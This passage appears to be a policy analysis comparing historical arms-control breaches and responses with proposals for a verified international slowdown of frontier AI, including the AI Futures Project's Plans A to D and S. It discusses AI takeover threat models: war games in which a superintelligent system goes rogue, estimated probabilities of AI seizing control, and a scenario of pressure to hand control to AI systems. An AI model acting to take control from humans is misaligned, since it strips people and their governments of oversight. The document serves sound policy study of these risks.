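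Hull treated Japan's silence as the reason for acting. In a later telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed telling the other parties that Japan's refusal to provide information left them "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain used similar reasoning when it invoked the clause around the start of April, according to the New Zealand press report *Navy Strength*, in the Papers Past archive. On 30 June the United States, Britain and France raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Hull had wanted no upper limit, and the British government told Parliament that 45,000 was the lowest figure the parties could agree on. Hansard also records that Britain promised to stay within 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same.

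The clause worked quickly even though the parties knew little, and it let them respond to Japan without abandoning the limits among themselves. But they had badly underestimated *Yamato*, which displaced 68,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, according to a Defense Department history. The US Navy's intelligence office returned to an estimate of 35,000 tons in 1942, and American analysts identified the real size of the guns only in February 1944, from a photograph. Even then, ship designers argued that such a vessel would be impractical.

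The clause also gave the countries that invoked it only permission to build, and a battleship takes years to complete. Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, cites the historian John Maurer's view that Britain and the United States rearmed so slowly that Japan was tempted to attack before they caught up. A Japanese government document from September 1941 supports this view, warning that the US Navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. In the U.S. Naval Institute account, Washington did more to prepare. Roosevelt had obtained approval for more than a hundred ships before Japan left the system, and his planners expected to benefit when the treaty's ban on fortifying Pacific islands lapsed.

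### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, though no treaty required them to stop. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and on 1 September it did. The White House announced the explosion that day, according to Realtime1960s' *Soviets Resume Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. On 5 September President Kennedy ordered underground tests but gave Khrushchev four more days to accept an offer to ban tests that produced fallout, according to *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961). Khrushchev rejected the offer, and the United States carried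 out its first test on 15 September. Within days, the Soviet Union had carried out eleven, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

Detecting the explosion was easy, but Washington had missed most of the preparations. A large test series takes months to organise, and the Soviet Union could do that work without breaking its promise. American intelligence also could not rule out secret tests during the moratorium, and the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) discusses what the Soviets might be doing if they had already tested secretly. The estimate does mention one warning sign, that Soviet negotiators had shown little interest in a test ban since early spring. It identifies pressure from the Soviet military as a major reason for resuming tests, and the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) names defence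 against missiles as probably the most urgent technical motive. Khrushchev instead blamed Western threats of war over Germany, as Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* reports.

In the terms of the previous section, the United States had a long response window. It could take two weeks to respond because one test series couldn't decide the Cold War. According to the same estimate, new designs were very unlikely to become working weapons in time to affect Soviet military strength over the next few months.

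The Soviet Union kept testing despite the American tests, and on 30 October it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons. In 1962 the United States resumed testing in the atmosphere. The two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were comparatively easy to detect from a distance, but allowed them underground, where the parties had never agreed on inspections. Burr and Montford (2003), introducing a collection of declassified documents, argue that the pressures for testing that ended the moratorium also shaped the treaty.

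### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention, then expanded its weapons programme, and was already breaking the convention when it took effect in March 1975. The expansion ran partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up around the time the treaty was completed.

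In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, but it could neither enter the site nor prove what had happened. American compliance reports accused Moscow of violating the Biological Weapons Convention throughout the 1980s, with no visible effect on the Soviet weapons programme. In the 1990s a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

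The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He reached Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested privately in Moscow. Their governments kept the matter quiet because they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, or endanger other arms agreements. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end.

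Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to allow visits to one another's facilities, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Western inspectors never entered Russia's military biological laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has stated in its compliance reports that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

The United States couldn't credibly threaten to match the Soviet programme. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, largely because his advisers thought such weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. Some former Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but the convention didn't provide for any.

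### The Krasnoyarsk radar, and a lawful American exit

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 tightly restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The drafters worried about large radars because they took years to build, and one built to warn of an attack might also guide interceptors. Article VI therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, where they could detect incoming missiles but would be badly placed to help defend the interior.

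In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, that faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. American satellites spotted it in mid-1983. Washington raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum for compliance disputes created by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. President Reagan's compliance report of January 1984 called it almost certainly a violation, and a year later his administration called it a violation without qualification. Moscow accused the United States of violating the treaty with its radars in Greenland and England.

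Pressure built up over several years. The Soviet Union let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished site in September 1987 and stopped construction the following month. The United States said it would not conclude START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons that both governments wanted, until the radar was dismantled. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze promised in September 1989 to dismantle it, and a month later he told the Soviet parliament that it had violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union then tore it down.

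Krasnoyarsk is the clearest case here of a state reversing a breach. The United States had something to withhold, and the violation was a huge, immobile building. The United States was also lucky that Gorbachev, who came to power two years after the discovery, wanted better relations with the West for many other reasons. No one can say whether the same pressure would have worked on his predecessors.

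The ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew from it. Article XV let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or hostile smaller states. President Putin called the decision a mistake, but it did not breach the treaty.

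Russia's immediate response was mild. The day after the withdrawal took effect, it said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear treaty that had never entered into force. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as an answer to American missile defences. A lawful withdrawal can still provoke a rival into an arms build-up, though the build-up may take many years to appear.

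### The INF Treaty, 2014–2019

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001.

In July 2014 the State Department's compliance report first stated that Russia had violated the treaty, by testing a ground-launched cruise missile of banned range. American officials had raised the issue privately with Moscow the year before, and they traced the tests back to the late 2000s. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised them. Russia first flew the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile over a shorter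 distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal alone, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia denied that the missile, known as the 9M729, could fly that far. It accused the United States of breaking the treaty by placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that, in Moscow's view, could also fire cruise missiles. Washington rejected the charge and spent more than three years trying to resolve the dispute over the Russian missile through diplomacy. During that time, according to American officials, Russia began to deploy the missile. In December 2017 the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. The treaty permitted this research as long as nobody flight-tested the missile.

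In December 2018, the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. When Russia didn't, Washington suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia kept its 9M729 missile. The United States left partly because of Russian cheating and partly because China, which wasn't a party, had built many missiles in the range the treaty banned.

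### New START, 2020–2026

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year. They agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

When Washington wanted to resume New START inspections, Russia refused. In August 2022 it told the United States that it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented Russian inspectors from working on equal terms. It then postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes. The State Department formally found Russia in non-compliance in January 2023. On 21 February Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but his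 government promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Washington called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty provided for withdrawal but not suspension.

The United States responded by withholding the treaty's benefits in stages. In March 2023 it stopped sharing its twice-yearly data. In June it stopped sending Russia most notifications about the movement and status of its missiles, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It kept to the warhead limit and offered to restore each measure if Russia complied again. Russia didn't, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely on the other's word and on what it could observe from a distance to judge compliance with the limits.

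### How long did detection and response take?

The table lists a breach as detected when the other side had enough evidence to accuse the state responsible. Whether the evidence was enough is partly a matter of judgment, particularly for the Soviet biological programme.

| Case | Act | Time to detection | Time from detection to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Japan lawfully begins *Yamato*, November 1937 | 2–3 months; over 6 years for its true size | About 5 months to a higher limit |
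| Test moratorium | Soviet test, September 1961 | Same day | 14 days to a US test |
| Biological weapons | Soviet programme continues after March 1975 | About 4 years to the anthrax leak; over 14 years to the defector | 11 months from the leak to a public accusation; 7 months from the defector to a private protest |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Construction begins, late 1970s | About 4 years | About 6 months to a public accusation; 6 years to a Soviet promise to dismantle |
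| ABM Treaty exit | Lawful US notice, December 2001 | Announced | 6 months to Russia's dropping START II |
| INF Treaty | Russian tests begin, late 2000s | About 5 years | Over 4 years to export restrictions; about 6 years to the treaty's end |
| New START | Russia blocks inspections, August 2022 | Announced | Just under 8 months to the first withheld data |

The announced acts were known at once, while the three hidden breaches took years to detect. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up, so a four-year delay in detection would be far too long. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI proposals, because no inspectors had access to the hidden activities when they began. The biological convention never had inspectors, the ABM Treaty relied on satellites, and INF inspections had ended. Under New START, inspectors made more than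 300 visits before the pandemic, and the United States did not find that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit. That record is encouraging for inspection at declared sites, but it is weak evidence that inspectors would find a data centre that a government has never declared.

Good evidence did not guarantee a quick response either. Officials needed time to protect intelligence sources, persuade allies and decide whether the breach mattered more than the rest of their relationship with the other state. A government that waited for as much proof as officials wanted of the INF violation would probably respond too late to an AI breakout. In 1938, governments acted faster because they treated a refusal to answer questions as evidence.

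### Does great-power arms control lack enforcement?

No court or international body enforced an arms agreement against a great power in any of these cases. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto measures against themselves. Critics often claim that nobody can enforce an arms agreement against a great power, and they are right if enforcement means punishment by a higher authority.

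Governments did, however, penalise each other. The Soviet Union fully reversed the Krasnoyarsk breach. Russia later admitted to the Soviet biological programme and closed at least part of it, although no one verified the rest. The other parties matched Japan's battleships in 1938, Soviet tests in 1961 and Russia's refusal to share information in 2023. In the INF case, the United States protested for years, then left the treaty, which allowed it to build the same class of weapon. There were also long periods when Washington accused Moscow of cheating but did little to penalise it. The clearest examples are the Soviet biological programme in the 1980s and the INF dispute between 2014 and 2017.

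These cases don't provide a success rate. They are well known because something went wrong, so they leave out governments that considered cheating and decided against it. They also involve the same few countries, and much of the progress on both Krasnoyarsk and biological weapons happened under one Soviet leader, Gorbachev.

Matching measures are useful only if the threat to match is believable. The United States could easily resume nuclear tests, which its weapons laboratories wanted anyway, but it had no wish to rebuild a germ-weapons programme. A government that expected an AI race to end in catastrophe would also find it hard to make a believable threat to join one.

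Whether a violation can be reversed depends on what the cheat gained from it. The Soviet Union could demolish a radar and keep no military advantage from it, but it couldn't unlearn the results of its 1961 tests. Its biologists still knew how to make their weapons after Yeltsin ordered the programme closed. With a covert AI project, inspectors could seize the chips and delete the models, but the researchers would remember any new algorithm they had found.

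## What can a government do if the rival refuses?

A state that refuses to join a slowdown has broken no promise, as Hull accepted when Japan left the naval treaty, so there is no violation to punish. The other side can change the offer, go ahead without the refuser or keep racing, and the best choice depends heavily on why the state refused.

### Why would a state say no?

A state that is ahead may refuse because it expects to win. Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, guessed in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that the United States was less likely than China to end up wanting a deal. He thought Americans would take the danger of losing control of AI more seriously, but would believe things were going fine because they were ahead.

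To agree to a slowdown, the leading state needs terms that stop its rival from overtaking it, or a reason to fear its own victory. Kokotajlo argues that winning could give one president or company chief dictatorial power, and that a nuclear rival that expected to lose might start a war first. These arguments should appeal to most legislators, soldiers and voters. They are weakest for the few people who might hold that power, including the American president, who would have to sign the agreement. Kokotajlo concedes that a president or chief executive could be tempted to race.

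A state that trails may fear that a slowdown would keep it in second place, and if so it needs room to catch up. It may also expect its position to improve if it waits. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese leaders currently think this and will want a deal only if they come to fear losing control of AI or realise that the American advantage in compute will last.

A state that distrusts inspection needs either less intrusive inspections or the right to inspect its rival just as closely. It may also be unable to pass an honest inspection. Kokotajlo points out that because of smuggling, Beijing may not know where all its chips are, and Washington would probably assume the missing chips were in a secret project. According to Hamamoto, Plan A has both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who declares missing chips.

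A rival that refuses because it doubts the danger may be the hardest to satisfy. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who, like him, don't. Thezvi thinks Lee is wrong but agrees that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose Plan A. Such a rival might still sign an agreement that would take effect only if joint tests found a specified dangerous ability.

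A government that waits for proof may act too late. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and companies. Kokotajlo says the players often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a superintelligent system had gone rogue. Role-play is weak evidence of what real governments would do, but it illustrates the risk of setting the threshold for action too high.

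Outsiders also have to guess why the rival is refusing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American story of a race with China may misrepresent what China is trying to do with AI. If so, Washington could easily mistake a worry about inspectors for an ambition to dominate, and make the wrong offer.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States made an offer of this kind when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, oversaw the first American draft. It concluded that inspectors couldn't reliably police national nuclear industries, because the same plants could serve reactors or bombs. An international authority would therefore own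 the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. It would spread the plants across many countries, so a state that seized the ones on its soil would alert everyone else and gain no decisive advantage. The draft contained no punishments for states that broke the rules.

In 1946 President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and Baruch added penalties for violators. On 14 June he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that punishment must be swift and certain, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the control system was working.

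Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would sign a convention that banned the production and use of nuclear weapons, and would destroy all existing bombs within three months after it took effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, committees would work out further controls, and the veto would stay.

Only the United States had atomic bombs, so Gromyko's plan required it to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs. Moscow had good reason to fear majority votes in a United Nations where most members sided with Washington. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, and Gromyko rejected the American plan.

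Baruch pressed for a vote before three members left the commission at the end of the year. On 30 December ten of the twelve members voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect, however, without the Security Council's approval. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared sites but still rejected international ownership. In June 1948 it vetoed the majority's proposals, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

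Acheson later wrote that the punishment clause added nothing to the plan and almost guaranteed a Soviet refusal. His first claim is persuasive, since no voting rule could make other countries go to war with a great power. The second is harder to establish, because Stalin may have been unwilling to accept any terms that left him without a bomb. He had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, his spies had obtained American designs, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote.

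Plan A reduces the problem of who goes first. Both countries have AI programmes to halt, so in the plan's first year they declare their chips, pause new training and inspect each other at the same time. The United States would still have more to lose if the agreement failed.

### Five possible responses

A government can combine several of these responses, or try one after another.

| Response | What it needs | What it gains | Main risk |
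|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down alone | A lead | Time for safety work without waiting for anyone | The rival catches up |
| Slow down for a fixed time and invite the rival to follow | Restraint that the rival can observe | A test of the rival's intentions at a limited cost | The rival uses the time to advance |
| Change the terms | Something the refuser values more than racing | The refuser's membership | The refuser takes the payment and leaves later |
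| Build a coalition without the refuser | Control over chips or markets that the refuser needs | Limits among the members, and a treaty others can join later | The refuser races ahead, or the world splits into hostile blocs |
| Continue to race | Confidence that it can control what it builds | No dependence on the rival's promises | Loss of control, or war |

### Slowing down alone

Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A should have had the United States regulate AI first and then invite China to match its rules. He argues that slowing American AI is the best way to slow Chinese AI, because Chinese companies get so many ideas from American ones. They can see which products succeed, and he assumes that Chinese spies obtain much of what American companies try to hide. Chinese developers also train models on the outputs of stronger models, a method called distillation.

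A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. The leader then slows down, and a share d of its slowdown passes through to the follower, which has less to copy. By the time the follower catches up, the leader has delayed its own progress by

D = L / (1 − d)

In the formula, the time gained doesn't depend on the size of the slowdown, because a gentler one gains less time each month but lasts for more months. With a lead of six months and no pass-through, the leader gains six months whether it halves its speed or stops completely. If half the slowdown passes through, it gains 12 months, which matches the catch-up time in Gan's main example. If 80% passes through, it gains 30 months. Nobody has measured the share that passes through, and it may well change as the gap narrows.

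Kokotajlo suggested that the US government require frontier AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thinks research and training now take about half, and he guessed that the limit would slow progress by 25 to 50%. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that the research share could fall to around 10%. The AI Futures Project has also suggested a temporary pause, and a rule that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

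A compute quota would be fairly easy to enforce, because officials would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing. It would also lower prices for customers. But Kokotajlo described the idea as tentative, and a company could try to pass off its own research agents as customers.

### Restraint with an invitation

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more cautious method called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a small concession in advance, explains that it is part of a wider policy, and carries it out on schedule whatever the rival says. It invites the rival to respond but doesn't demand a particular response. If the rival reciprocates the concession, the next one can be larger, but the government responds firmly if the rival exploits it. The government keeps enough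 weapons to defend itself throughout.

President Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963. In a speech at American University, he announced new test-ban talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within five weeks. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni described these exchanges in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as a real-world trial of the theory.

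Conditions favoured the trial. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and both countries had recently finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they initially lost little by stopping. Each could also detect the other's atmospheric tests.

The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 went further. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two governments had taken nine years to negotiate START. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons under the initiatives, but there was no treaty or inspection, and American officials later accused Russia of keeping some weapons it had promised to eliminate.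 Bush also had an unusual reason to move fast, because a coup attempt in Moscow the month before had raised fears about who would control Soviet weapons if the country fell apart.

Gorbachev had less success when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration replied that it still needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, then resumed testing in February 1987. The eighteen-month halt had not changed American policy, though the Soviet Union had kept its ability to retaliate.

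A government that applied the method to AI could stop all training runs above a certain size for 90 days and say what response it would accept. If it had a six-month lead and its rival carried on at full speed, it would lose half that lead. Satellites can't show whether a data centre is training a model, so the government would also have to invite inspectors in, or its rival would have little reason to believe that training had stopped. A shorter halt would risk less but give the rival less time to decide.

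### Changing the terms

A state that refuses might join if someone paid it enough. In the payoff game from earlier, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state. If the leader expects 3.5 from a race and the follower expects 0.5, the leader will refuse. But restraint is worth 6 in total and racing only 4, so the follower could pay the leader between 0.5 and 2.5 and both would be better off. If the leader expected more than 5.5 from the race, the follower would do better to race than to pay enough to persuade it.

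A government could offer the rival money, a larger share of the permitted compute or access to its own AI systems in return for joining. It could also make a concession in another dispute, which diplomats call issue linkage. For instance, Washington could relax its chip controls if Beijing accepted inspections. Delivering the benefits in stages would be sensible, so that a state that left the agreement would lose the rest. However, generous offers might encourage other countries to refuse in the hope of getting similar terms.

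The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a successful example of paying holdouts to join. China and India stayed out until its members agreed in 1990 to help developing countries pay for substitutes. The initial fund was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Payment may be less persuasive in an AI slowdown, because the ozone-destroying chemicals had substitutes and neither country hoped to dominate the world by using them.

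Plan A also changes who benefits. Hamamoto reports that, beyond the shares of compute Forethought cites for the United States and China, the plan would leave 45% for everyone else, mainly nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip industries. The United States would lose its lead, which makes the terms attractive to Beijing but could make them unacceptable to Washington.

An agreement designed to please Washington would have the opposite problem. It might preserve the American lead, keep the chip controls and subject China to more inspection than the United States, in which case China would be promising to stay behind. In the AI Futures Project's short stories about Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

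Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. His objection is fair for the agreement itself, which Plan A mostly takes for granted, but less fair for what follows, because Plan A covers cheating and collapse. The problem also applies to third countries. Plan A would put new Chinese data centres in Canada so that the United States could seize them if the deal collapsed, and one critic quoted by thezvi can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing.

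Kokotajlo replies that political limits can change very quickly. The Soviet Union and the United States became allies after Hitler's invasion, and he says the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to stopping the deployment of a Claude model. The second example is only partly relevant, because it shows that Washington can restrict an American company at short notice, which is much easier than letting Chinese officials inspect one.

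### Going ahead without the refuser

States can also sign an agreement among themselves and let the refuser join later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without China and France, two of the five nuclear powers. China denounced the treaty as discriminatory. France refused to sign but said it would behave as if it had. Both joined in 1992, when about 140 other countries were already members.

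Joining was easy for France and China because neither had to disarm. The treaty lets countries keep nuclear weapons if they tested one before 1967, and France had done so in 1960 and China in 1964. The Gulf War had also exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and China wanted to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen Square killings. Both countries therefore joined, but only after 22 years. In the meantime China built up its arsenal and, according to declassified American documents, helped Pakistan with its bomb.

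An AI coalition probably couldn't wait that long. It could tolerate a refuser that was far behind, or one that depended on its members for chips, but a refuser with plenty of compute could overtake everyone who had slowed down. To guard against this, members could agree that the limits would take effect only once countries with a certain share of the world's compute had joined. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule, requiring ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with outsiders, which made refusal more expensive.

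### Plans B, C, D and S

The AI Futures Project considered three alternatives to Plan A for an American president, Plans B, C and D, and each could serve as a fallback if negotiations failed. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how long the takeoff would last under each plan, from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that could take control from humans. The table uses his estimates as Hamamoto reports them. Each plan's delay is how much longer its takeoff would last than Plan D's.

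| Plan | Takeoff | Delay compared with Plan D | Chance that humans avoid an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | About 5 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China, with physical attacks | About 3 years | About 2 years | 50% for Plan B overall | 25% for Plan B overall |
| B: sabotage China, by cyber means only | About 2 years | About 1 year | As above | As above |
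| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | About 6 months | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | About 1 month | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | None | 25% | 10% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The estimated delay in takeoff is also shorter than the ten-year delay in the story. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement has superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030, while the takeoff estimate covers only the period until AI could seize control.

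Under Plan B, the United States forms a coalition without the rival that refused and backs it with force. The president invites friendly countries to share American AI and labels any country that declines an adversary. The main US companies merge their staff, algorithms and compute into one project under the president's ultimate control, while the United States sabotages Chinese AI. By 2031 the president faces pressure either to hand over control to AI systems or to escalate towards war. Its authors have "complicated feelings" about the plan. It might gain more time than domestic regulation, but a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. Lifland gives Plan B the same chance of a great future as Plan C+, even though Plan B gains more time.

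Under Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. The case for it depends on the chance of keeping control, and estimates of that chance vary widely. Ryan Greenblatt gives humans a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover, while Kokotajlo gives them 10%. Racing might eventually lead the rival to negotiate if it realised it was losing, as Kokotajlo thinks China may, but by then there might be little time left to build a verification system.

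A government that races also needs a plan for what to do if it wins. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what good it does a country to reach human-level AI before its rivals and then let them catch up. To stay ahead, the winner would have to use its lead to stop them, and a rival that expected this would have a strong reason to act first.

Plan S would halt frontier AI indefinitely. In the story, the president proposes a global moratorium and China agrees. Governments ban research on better algorithms, but people can keep using existing models. Lifland's comparison gives no takeoff estimate for Plan S, but progress in the story is at least ten times slower than before the ban. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, but they worry that it would collapse within a decade or so, and that researchers would by then have learned less about making advanced AI safe than under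 Plan A.

Nate Soares of MIRI draws the opposite conclusion in a comment quoted by thezvi. He expects people working with AI on safety to reach wrong answers and press ahead, and thinks Plan A is most likely to help by producing evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. Even if he is right, Plan S is a poor response if a major power refuses to take part. Kokotajlo points out that projects operating openly under Plan A could speed up to stay ahead of a covert one, whereas countries that had stopped completely could not. The same would apply to a rival that raced openly.

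### What if Washington refuses?

China is behind, and if Kokotajlo is right that ideas flow mainly from American companies to Chinese ones, a pause by China alone would hardly affect American progress. But Beijing could make an American refusal harder to defend by declaring its chips, pausing large training runs for a few months and inviting foreign experts to check. In 1986, during Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, Soviet authorities let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration still refused to stop testing, but the scientists had shown that monitoring on Soviet soil was possible.

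Other countries have more direct leverage over American companies. A single Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea manufacture many of the chips. These countries could sell only to buyers who accepted a slowdown, but they rely on the United States for security or trade, and it would be extremely dangerous for Taiwan in particular to join China in a campaign against Washington. A coalition without the United States would also start with only about a fifth of the world's compute, based on Forethought's figure of 80% for the American share.

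In the Plan C story, Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let countries like them build frontier AI too. They fail because the United States still won't admit Chinese inspectors. They might do better by offering their own inspectors, whom Washington could trust not to report everything to Beijing, although China would also have to accept them. They could also require any company selling AI in their markets to prove that it trained its models within agreed limits. This requirement would cost American companies revenue but wouldn't stop them from developing more powerful systems for their own use or for the US government.

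A later US president could reverse a predecessor's refusal. Kokotajlo notes that much of the American public already wants heavy regulation of AI whatever other countries do, and Plan A relies on the 2028 election to produce a president willing to negotiate. Meanwhile, China and the middle powers could agree on inspection rules, test inspection equipment at their own data centres and leave the treaty open for the United States to join.

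## How much pressure can sanctions and chip export controls apply?

A government that can't persuade its rival to join a slowdown can try economic pressure. Export controls restrict the sale of particular goods, while sanctions cut off trade or finance more broadly. Either can be used for denial, which means keeping the rival from getting what it needs to advance, or for compellence, which means using a threat to make it do something, such as sign an agreement. Compellence works only if the rival's leaders change their minds, but denial works whatever they decide, as long as the rival ends up with less compute.

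A measure can deny a rival chips without compelling it to agree. The two aims also conflict, because a government trying to compel its rival must be willing to lift the measure once the rival agrees, and a government that wants to deny the rival chips has no reason to do that.

### Who can withhold what?

An AI chip begins as a design, usually from an American company such as Nvidia. A lithography machine then uses light to print the circuits onto silicon. The best machines come from the Dutch company ASML and use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a short enough wavelength to print fine lines in a single exposure. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

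The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but hasn't said who manufactures the memory.

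| Input | Main suppliers | Governments that can withhold it | Alternative for the country cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei and Cambricon |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Older machines, at a higher cost per chip |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, in smaller volumes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Smuggled stock, and later the Chinese company CXMT |
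| Refined rare earths | Chinese refiners | China | Stockpiles, and new refineries that take years to build |

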